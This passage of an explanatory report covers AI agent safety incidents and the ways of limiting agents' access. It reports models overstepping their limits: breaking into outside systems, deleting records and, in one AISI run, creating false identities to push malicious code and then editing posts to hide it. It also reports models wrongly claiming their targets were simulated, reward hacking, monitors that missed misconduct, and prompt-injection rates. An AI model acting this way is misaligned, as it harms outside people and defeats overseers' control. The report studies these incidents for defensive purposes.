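Anthropic also restarted the research model's run from various points. The model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 responded better to clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and attacked much less often after the researchers added them. It already recognised that the company was real, so its more important mistake may have been about permission.

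The September report added that Opus 4.7 had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It also described a fourth incident, in January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. This brought the total to seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Anthropic then built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and tested Mythos 5 and newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it hard to predict how they would behave on the real internet.

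### The UK test with internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident that same July, but without the false statement about access. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models. The developers' filters against hacking were off here too.

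In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test:

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

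One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the 10 runs were not fully independent. In its own incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other agents or to hide evidence.

The agents' instructions were less clear-cut than in Anthropic's tests. AISI had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had not previously thought this necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the test. That may have encouraged the behaviour, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge.

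AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agents had left and notify the people they had contacted. It found some limited effects on outside systems but no harm from them. It also admits that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on alert people rather than technical barriers.

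The comparison shows that an agent can attack outsiders even without a prompt that falsely says it has no internet access, but not that the UK agents knew they were dealing with real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether they knew, using a simulated recreation of the test at AISI. Mythos 5 often concluded for invalid reasons that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

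Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, although the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. They advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model wrote that it was in a simulation. Their advice seems right for these models, because the models' statements about what was real sometimes served to justify an action.

### What Anthropic and AISI changed

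Both organisations concluded that their tests had depended on too few safeguards. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) explains that Anthropic had relied largely on the test environment being set up correctly. Anthropic paused outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. It also paused some of its riskier training environments.

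Before resuming its tests, Anthropic moved high-risk ones to more isolated environments and added a monitor that can block an action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. It also asked partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to run tests without an internet connection by default, and to verify this before each evaluation. It asked them to confirm that each task has a solution too, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for one elsewhere.

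Anthropic also now recommends that prompts tell a model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The latter describes the model's affordances, so it becomes false if someone leaves a connection open, and the model may then conclude that whatever it has reached can't be the internet. An instruction not to access the internet still applies when the isolation fails, though it works only if the model follows it.

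AISI made comparable changes. It is adding finer controls on network access, and staff must now justify connecting a test to the internet. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run. Its general monitoring detected the July incident only after the agents had acted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that by October, open internet access was no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI (2026) says such protections are meant to prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

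Anthropic also checked whether monitors would have caught its three main incidents. The new live monitors reliably detected the behaviour. The classifiers that review actions in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that relies on a model's account of its situation can therefore repeat the model's mistake.

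Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR. Independence matters here because nearly all the public evidence about these incidents comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong.

### What incidents can be evidence for

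A single well-documented incident can show that something is possible. In the PocketOS incident, an agent found and used a credential that nobody had meant to give it. Incidents are much less useful for estimating how often agents cause harm, because they become known only when someone notices them. An angry founder with a ruined database has good reason to write about it, while a company that quietly restores a file may tell nobody. Some people may also blame an agent for a human mistake, as seems to have happened in Sweden, so the public record can include false cases as well as leave out real ones.

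Most reports also leave out how much the agents were used, so readers can't work out how often accidents happen. Ten deleted databases would be alarming in a thousand agent sessions, but a very small number in a hundred million. Crane doesn't say how many tasks PocketOS's agents had completed without trouble, and the Reddit post describes a single accident on one website.

Anthropic's review is a partial exception because it gives the total number of runs, and six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This is not the chance that an agent doing ordinary work will break into a company, because the models were instructed to hack something and ran without the usual filters. The six runs were also not independent, since four repeated the same test with the same misleading company name.

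The first search also missed the January incident, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them, selected by an automated scan, and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. This makes the total more credible, but dividing seven runs by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate, because many of the transcripts probably came from tasks that offered no opportunity to attack anyone.

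AISI found out-of-scope actions, including failed attempts, in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) of a single difficult challenge with an open connection. Anthropic's much lower rate counts successful break-ins across a wide range of tests, so the difference is little evidence of which organisation's agents behaved worse, especially as Mythos 5 was responsible for incidents at both.

Comparisons between models are also weak when each faced a different situation. In July, the newest model in Anthropic's review appeared the most careful, but resampling suggested that it would usually have continued. A company reading only the original transcripts could have mistaken one lucky run for progress.

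The amount of damage can also be misleading about how an agent behaved. PocketOS got its data back because its hosting company could restore it, and the open-source project escaped malicious code because a maintainer was paying attention. If the hosting company had kept no copy or the maintainer had approved the code, the same behaviour would have had much worse consequences.

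## How far does limiting the available actions prevent harm?

Anthropic and AISI both responded to their July 2026 incidents by restricting what their test agents could reach. Such limits can help even if nobody understands why an agent misbehaved. But someone has to choose the right limits and keep them in place once they become inconvenient.

### The argument for limiting access

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, gives a detailed argument for limiting the actions available to AI systems. Loss of control means that people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. The paper covers outcomes ranging from great damage that is very hard to contain to human extinction.

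Stix and colleagues think developers should ideally find out which capabilities and propensities make a system dangerous and hold back any model that has them, but they conclude that policymakers can't use this approach yet. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities matter. For example, the EU's code of practice and the International AI Safety Report, an expert review, both list deception and self-replication, but the report adds persuasion and hacking. Researchers also disagree about whether a system would have to copy itself to escape control. Nobody has established how much of any capability is too much, or how to judge a system that combines several.

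They therefore recommend acting on three things outside the model:

- **Deployment context**, meaning the job and the setting. Decision-makers should ask whether the context is high-stakes, as in critical infrastructure, the military or AI research, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. A model that transcribes old documents for an army poses less risk than the same model in a targeting system.
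- **Affordances.** They should ask whether the job needs each one, consider every action it would make possible, and allow for the chance that a future system could manipulate users into giving it more.
- **Permissions.** They should grant the minimum the job needs and weigh the benefits of each permission against the loss of human oversight. The warning about manipulation applies here too.

Some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, they would reject whatever the benefits.

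This approach doesn't require a precise threshold, but it still requires judgements about capability. For example, one item on the paper's checklist is whether the system is good enough at manipulation to talk users into giving it more access. The approach also involves considering every action an affordance allows, which is realistic for a calendar tool but not for a shell.

### Applying the steps to a company's agent

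Suppose an online furniture shop wants an agent to answer customers' emails and manage its cloud accounts, through which it rents the computers that run its website. The agent should switch off computers that nobody is using.

The shop isn't critical infrastructure, so the context is not high-stakes in the paper's sense. A mistake could still spread, because switching off the wrong computer might stop the website and the warehouse orders that depend on it. A water company considering the same agent would need a much stricter review. The shop can then go through each kind of access:

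| Access | What could go wrong | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Send email | The agent sends confidential information to a stranger | An employee approves each message |
| Delete email | The shop loses correspondence permanently | The agent can archive messages but not delete them |
| Open company files | The agent attaches a private file to an email | The agent sees one folder, and only staff can add files to it |
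| Read calendars | The agent reveals a private appointment | The agent sees only which times are free |
| Browse the web | The agent gains abilities the job doesn't need | The shop doesn't grant it |
| Switch off cloud computers | The website goes down | The computers that run the website are off limits |
| Create cloud logins | The agent gives itself more access | The shop doesn't grant it |

The first five limits come from Stix and colleagues' example of an agent that manages an inbox. The last two apply their method to cloud accounts. They warn that an agent able to manage credentials there could rent computers for itself or raise its own privileges. The shop's agent writes to people, so it could also ask an employee for a login. The shop could guard against that by requiring a second person to approve any new access.

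Prompt injection was deliberately left out of the inbox example, which is a serious omission because the agent reads strangers' mail. The furniture shop's agent would have all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two, so that rule would also require supervision.

A review done before launch goes out of date when someone connects a new account to the model. Stix and colleagues recommend repeating the review at regular intervals and whenever the risks change. In 2023, Sharkey and colleagues proposed audits of new affordances that would involve risk assessments, scenario planning and tests. They also wanted worrying test results to trigger an enforceable plan, such as pausing training or stopping a release, because otherwise there is little point in running the tests.

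The proposal was meant for catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI systems, but a small company could use a simple version of it by requiring a review whenever an agent gains the ability to delete data, spend money or create credentials.

### Practical ways to limit access

Least privilege is the security rule that a system gets only the access its task needs. People often don't know what access that is until an agent has tried the task. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a way to identify the permissions a coding agent needs. Testers run the task once with every permission, then repeat it with a different permission removed each time. For ten permissions, this takes 11 runs, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

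Removing a permission to see whether an agent still succeeds can mislead in both directions. If the agent can look up a customer's address in either the email archive or the order database, it will succeed when one is removed but fail when both are, so each permission looks unnecessary when tested alone. A failed run doesn't prove that the missing permission was necessary, because the agent may have failed for another reason.

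Read-only access prevents an agent from changing anything directly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 98.1% of surveyed software practitioners were more willing to grant it than other kinds of access. But read-only access doesn't protect secrets if the agent can also send messages. Reading can also lead to wider access, as when the PocketOS agent found a powerful token in a file.

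A spending cap limits the financial damage from a mistake if it applies to total spending. In the simulated bank described earlier, a cap on each transfer didn't stop a model from sending $2,000 in two parts. A cap of $200 a day would limit a week's losses to $1,400 however the agent divided its payments. It wouldn't prevent harmful actions that involve no payment, such as deleting a database.

Making deletions and edits reversible limits the harm they can do. Railway now keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours. Claude Code's automated review lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check because programmers can inspect the changes through version control. Nobody can take back a leaked password or an email that a customer has read, so actions that could expose passwords or send emails need a check beforehand.

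Access can also grow in stages. Sharkey and colleagues propose releasing a system first to trusted evaluators and later to the public, with an audit before each stage. The furniture shop could begin by letting its agent draft replies and suggest which computers to switch off. Such trials are much better at revealing common mistakes than rare ones. If an agent makes a disastrous error in one task in 10,000, a trial of 500 tasks has about a 5% chance of including one.

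### How carefully do people approve requests?

Many of these limits depend on a person approving the riskier actions. Claude Code users approve nearly every request, but the approval rate doesn't show how carefully they check, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. During a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

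In a test published by Anthropic, only 13.6% of testers rejected a harmful command when asked to approve it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so people protecting their own data might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published when it made automated review the default. Even so, the decline over a session suggests that frequent requests make people less careful.

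People's own accounts of how they review requests are more reassuring, though less reliable. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent to save time.

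Some approval requests are also too unclear for users to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same cases, the request didn't make the effect clear. For example, someone who approves the command `python3 setup.py` also approves whatever code is in that file.

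Asking users for permission less often doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

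| How the participants controlled the assistant | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or denied every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Decided only what a model passed on to them | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules in advance for four kinds of action | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The people who set rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" 81% of the time. When the assistant asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on every action. Yan can't isolate the reason, because the three designs differed in several ways and some of the rule-setters joined after random assignment had ended. Some approvals may also have been deliberate, since most people in every group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful.

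Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan shows users what the agent is trying to do, so they can compare it with what they want. Asking users to approve a plan and blocking actions outside it might therefore work better than asking them to approve dozens of separate actions, although these figures don't test that directly.

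Automated review avoids the problem of human fatigue, but it still makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. The classifier let 17% of them through and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, asking the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against using the classifier to replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

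*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that automatic checkers were better at separating authorised from unauthorised actions when the request stated what the agent was allowed to do. The checkers still made 40 errors, and in 26 of them they allowed an unauthorised action.

### Testing an agent before giving it access

A company can also test what an agent does with a tool before giving the agent access. A chat test isn't enough, as Yu and colleagues argued from their simulated bank. But testing on live accounts risks the harm the company wants to avoid, so most testers simulate the tools.

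ToolEmu (Ruan and colleagues, 2023) was an early benchmark that tested agents with simulated tools. If the agent requests a bank transfer, a language model writes a plausible response, so the testers don't need a working banking system. Another model judges whether the agent did anything dangerous. The benchmark covered 36 sets of tools and 144 test cases. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the safest agent failed 23.9% of the time, and that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were valid real-world risks. Almost a third of the apparent failures may therefore have come from the simulation or the judge. False alarms are still a problem, although the agents tested are long out of date.

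By early 2026, researchers had published at least 40 benchmarks of how safely agents behave. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four of them and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when they show no agreement overall. W was 0.10, no better than chance. The four benchmarks covered different risks, including harmful requests and prompt injection, so a model can do well on one and badly on another. A company should therefore test for the harm that its own tools make possible, because a good overall safety score may be weak evidence that a model will avoid that harm.

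Existing benchmarks may not cover that harm. Li and colleagues found that most of them test how agents respond to outside pressure, such as from an attacker or a malicious user, rather than testing for problems that start with the agent. The furniture shop would learn little from them about whether its agent might switch off the wrong computer.

Testers also need to know why an agent refused. An agent that refuses because a request sounds suspicious may still exceed its authority when a request sounds ordinary. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect authorisation, therefore classifies the reasons for refusals. In one set of prompt injection tests, agents that had information about what they were authorised to do cited it in 87% to 92% of their refusals.

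### Do simulated tools predict real behaviour?

Many recent tests still run entirely in simulation. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), for example, every tool returns invented results and changes only the simulation's own records. This is safe, but the findings apply to real work only if the simulated tools behave like real ones.

*MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated versions of 14 tools from Lark, an office application, with the real ones, using 50 records of real use, half of which ended in failure. Simulated tools based only on documentation tended to return generic error messages, which matters because agents rely on these messages to decide what to do next. Adding data on how the real tools behaved made the simulated responses about three times as similar to real ones on two measures of text similarity.

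Simulated users can be unrealistic too. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 language models playing users. The simulated users made tasks easier, which inflated the agents' success rates.

The best evidence that simulation can predict behaviour comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the later turns, and had a new model write the next response. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred and later compared these rates with those in actual use.

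Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For types of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

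GPT-5.4 engaged in "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, 35.2 times per 100,000 responses, about 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest prediction errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including tools whose results depend on outside systems. If the simulated environment had matched the real one perfectly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. In a separate test of agents that used many tools, they report raising the rate at which simulated runs passed for real ones from 11.6% to 49.5%, where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable.

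These results support using simulation to estimate how often fairly common misbehaviour occurs in chat. They provide less evidence about agents, because the main study excluded Codex and the API, through which many agents run. Very rare actions are also hard to find this way. An agent that destroys a database once in ten million tasks would probably not do so in a sample of a million tasks.

### Objections to limiting access

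Permissions for individual tasks take work to maintain. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new capability and many tasks need network access. Users often respond by writing very broad rules, such as the ones many Claude Code users wrote to allow every Python command. Strict rules can also block legitimate work. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), 22 test runs produced false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had approved the recipient in ordinary prose, but the software's list of permitted recipients didn't reflect that approval.

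Software could make some of these permission decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 205 people about what data they would let agents use, then built a preliminary model to predict such decisions. But a system trained on people's past approvals may reproduce their bad habits. Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

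Limits also make agents less useful, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge, but the effect varies a great deal. Archiving emails instead of deleting them makes almost no difference to the furniture shop, but approving every reply removes much of the agent's benefit. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted automated review completed about 25% more code changes, although people who chose it may already have been more productive. Limits can even improve results. In Kanchi's experiment, a rule against interfering with another agent's work let both agents finish on time.

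Competition makes limits harder to maintain, because a company that restricts its agents' access may lose business to one that allows more. Stix and colleagues expect economic and military pressure to keep widening access until some systems have, or could obtain, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something went wrong. They call this a "state of vulnerability" and argue that society would then have to contain the danger indefinitely, through measures such as testing, monitoring and emergency plans.

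They are right that nobody can guarantee a system will never malfunction, and that is a reason for caution. But their conclusion that loss of control would probably follow eventually doesn't show how urgent the danger is, because they don't estimate the yearly risk. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of a disaster would be about 1% over ten years and 63% over a thousand.

Capable systems may get around their limits, for example by persuading someone to give them more access. This is a reason to limit everything an agent can reach, not only its listed tools. Companies can remove stray passwords and require more than one employee to approve new access. Claude Code's classifier should block an agent that searches for other credentials after a login fails. These measures would probably help with today's agents, but there is no good evidence on how well they would work against a system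 much better than its operators at persuasion or hacking.

### Capability thresholds

Many AI companies' safety frameworks put more weight on a model's capabilities than on the actions available to it. A company sets a threshold for a dangerous capability, tests its models against it, and adds protections or delays release if a model reaches it. In 2025, Anthropic had a threshold for models that could fully do the job of one of its entry-level remote researchers. Google DeepMind's equivalent threshold was for a model that had already made AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

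The main advantage of capability thresholds is that a model keeps its capabilities wherever it is used. If someone steals its weights, the developer's limits on its actions no longer apply, so the developer needs strong security before that happens. The developer also can't inspect every business that uses the model, but it can test the model once before release.

The two companies' thresholds also illustrate Stix and colleagues' complaint, because neither directly defines when a system could escape human control. One describes a job and the other an effect on the pace of research. Thresholds for extreme capabilities do little to prevent ordinary accidents like the one involving the PocketOS agent, which needed only a token and the ability to send one request.

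### Making broad access safe through alignment

Another approach is to align the model well enough that it can safely have broad access. An aligned model could handle cases that permissions can't. For example, the furniture shop's agent must be able to write to customers, and permissions can't block misleading replies while allowing honest ones. The same problem appeared in the earlier experiments on authorised actions, such as when an agent exaggerated its own incident to get ahead of another agent.

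There is good evidence that preventing harm depends on the model as well as its permissions. Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Model | Full access, no review | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models, average | 0.09% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

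Automated review made GPT-5.6 Sol much safer, but the Claude models without it were safer still. The testers used their own browser connection, which left out some of both companies' protections, and OpenAI has since updated its review system. The test measured only resistance to attackers, which is one part of acting as people intend. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) also found large differences between agents in a small test. It gave coding agents the same rules and tested them at the same four boundaries, and most of the problems there came from one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model.

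Alignment is difficult to verify, however. Sharkey and colleagues point out that one example can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but showing how it tends to behave requires testing it in a representative range of situations. Stix and colleagues add that even a perfectly aligned system could malfunction. For example, users of GPT-2 and GPT-3 found that a few rare strings of text produced bizarre answers that had nothing to do with the models' goals.

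### Where the approaches conflict and where they help each other

The approaches lead to different decisions about a model that has behaved well in every test. Someone who relies on alignment would see a reason to give it more access, while someone who applies least privilege would still deny it any access its task doesn't require. The approaches also differ on a highly capable model with a narrow job in a sealed environment. Under a capability threshold, a company might not be allowed to use the model at all, but reviewers who consider its context, affordances and permissions might approve it.

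Tight limits can also hide evidence about alignment. If the furniture shop's agent has never been able to delete anything, its clean record doesn't show what it would do with that permission. Gradual release and realistic simulations let people observe the agent with more access while keeping the damage from a mistake small.

Limits on actions, capability tests and alignment also depend on one another. Capability tests help a company work out which limits an agent could get round, and Sharkey and colleagues would require more auditing as either capabilities or affordances grow. A better-aligned agent runs into its limits less often, so people have fewer requests to check. Limits reduce the damage when alignment fails. Stix and colleagues present their framework as a complement to work on capabilities and propensities.

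Combining safeguards works best when they fail for different reasons. Anthropic hides Claude's explanations from the classifier that checks its actions, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve something dangerous. But the classifier is also a Claude model and receives the same instructions from the user. It missed 17% of the real cases in which Claude had gone too far, compared with 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data. One possible explanation is that vague instructions misled both the agent and the classifier, although the two sets contained different kinds of actions and there were only 52 real cases.

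## Who decides what an agent may do on someone else's system?

An agent can act on an outside system only if that system accepts the action. Suppose a man asks a shopping agent to buy printer paper from an online shop where he has an account. He gives the agent his password, and the agent's developer lets it use a browser and spend up to $40. But the shop's terms ban AI agents. Even if the agent can place the order, the shop can cancel it, close the account or block the agent's next visit.

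The shop's owner could also let agents place orders, for example by publishing an MCP server with a tool for it, or charge them for each request. The affordance therefore depends on the shop as well as on the permissions the developer sets. An effective block makes the purchase impossible, whereas a ban in the small print is what Norman calls a convention, which an agent can ignore.

When a customer permits an agent's action and the shop doesn't, it isn't obvious whose decision counts. A US appeals court considered this question in 2026 in a dispute between Amazon and the AI search company Perplexity.

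### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon.

Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), set out the company's complaint in a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist*. According to the letter, Amazon noticed in August 2025 that Perplexity's Comet was presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser, and asked Perplexity to identify its agents openly. Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked Comet. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got round the block.

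Websites usually recognise a browser by its user-agent string, a line of text that the browser sends with each request. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. The string is weak evidence of a browser's identity because the browser's maker can set it to any text.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

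Amazon argued that a customer's permission wasn't enough once Amazon had told Perplexity to stay out. It relied on a 2016 case in which the same appeals court held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook had blocked it. Amazon also said that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option, and that attackers could hijack it through prompt injection.

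Perplexity compared the Assistant to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Amazon replied that Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Perplexity also accused Amazon of stifling competition to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

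On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet enters accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Digital Commerce 360, 2026). The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order before it took effect and overturned it on 4 August.

The appeals judges based their decision on who had accessed Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. "Whoever" means a person, and the judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They concluded that the customer was the person using the tool, because Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminally liable for using an agent.

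Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) stresses that the decision is narrow. The court judged only whether Amazon was likely to win under the two hacking laws. It left open contract claims and whether the result could differ for agents that have more autonomy or connect directly to a website's servers.

Two agents could therefore buy the same paper for the same customer and have different legal positions, because one runs in a browser on the customer's laptop and the other in its developer's data centre. That distinction makes sense for a law written to stop people breaking into computers, but it is a poor way to decide who should be responsible for a mistaken order, which looks the same to the shop in both cases.

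The ruling also didn't oblige Amazon to serve agents. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, in which it now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges. The case is back in the lower court, and the rulings on the injunction didn't settle whether Perplexity broke any contract.

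Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the assistant. Customers who sent Muse to the shop saw a message that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's terms. Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant uses passwords from secure storage without being able to see them.

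### Infrastructure for agents

Part of the dispute arose because Amazon had no reliable way to recognise Perplexity's agent or limit what it did in a customer's account. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose shared systems for managing interactions like this, which they compare to HTTPS, the protocol that lets people send a card number to a website securely. Their proposals have three purposes.

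One approach is to tie an agent's actions to a responsible party. Identity binding would link the agent to a legally accountable person or company. An agent ID would distinguish one running agent from another, and certificates could confirm facts about it, such as a spending limit. If one agent placed a hundred false orders, the shop could block that agent and pursue whoever was behind it without shutting out every customer who uses the same product.

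Other proposals would shape interactions while they happen. A separate channel for agents would let the shop slow down automated traffic during an overload while people continued to shop. An oversight layer would let a user or company stop an agent. Commitment devices would help agents make a deal when they have no reason to trust each other, for instance by having a third party hold the payment until the goods arrive.

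Finally, the shop and the agent's developer would need ways to detect and undo harm. They could share incident reports, and a rollback system could cancel an agent's actions, much as a bank can reverse a fraudulent payment. But a rollback would not settle who pays if the shop has already shipped the paper.

An agent ID is of little use to a shop that doesn't trust the organisation that issued it, and a certificate about an agent's behaviour may be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. An ID also doesn't prevent hijacking. A hijacked agent would still present a valid ID, although the ID would make it easier to trace what happened.

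### How delegated authorisation works

The man in the example gave his agent a password, which allows it to do anything he can do in his account. Delegated authorisation gives an agent limited access of its own. The usual method is OAuth, a standard that websites already use when, for example, a person lets a printing service open an online photo album. MCP uses it too. For the shopping agent, it would work like this:

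1. The agent's developer registers the agent's software with the shop, so the shop can tell which product is asking for access.
2. The agent sends the man's browser to the shop's own login page, along with a list of the permissions it wants, such as searching products and placing orders.
3. He logs in there and approves or refuses the request. The agent never receives his password.
4. The shop sends the agent's software a short-lived code, which the software exchanges for an access token. The token is a credential that covers only the approved permissions and usually expires.
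5. The software attaches the token to each request, and the shop checks that the token is valid and covers the action.
6. The man or the shop can cancel the token later without changing his password.

This process requires the shop's consent. If the shop doesn't register the software or offer a permission for placing orders, the agent can't get a token to place them.

When an agent uses an ordinary OAuth token, the token may show which product is acting but not which running copy, and it needn't record the task. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking three tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token records that the user has authorised the agent to act within stated limits. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the service receiving the request could follow the chain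 back to a person.

Someone can grant an agent a narrow permission only if the system offers one. PocketOS lost its database through a token that allowed far more than its purpose required. A shop that offers a single permission for "orders" would create a similar problem, because an agent sent to buy paper could use that permission to buy a television.

### What payment protocols add

Card payments are normally designed for a person who looks at the price and presses a button. When an agent makes the purchase instead, a bank dealing with a complaint can't easily tell whether the customer agreed to it, the agent made a mistake or a thief was in control.

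Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a customer has authorized an agent to buy. If the customer is present, the shop signs a cart with the exact items and price, and the customer then signs a mandate for that cart. If the customer wants the agent to buy something later on its own, he signs his conditions in advance, such as one box of A4 paper for at most $40 before Friday. Another mandate shows the bank and card network that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

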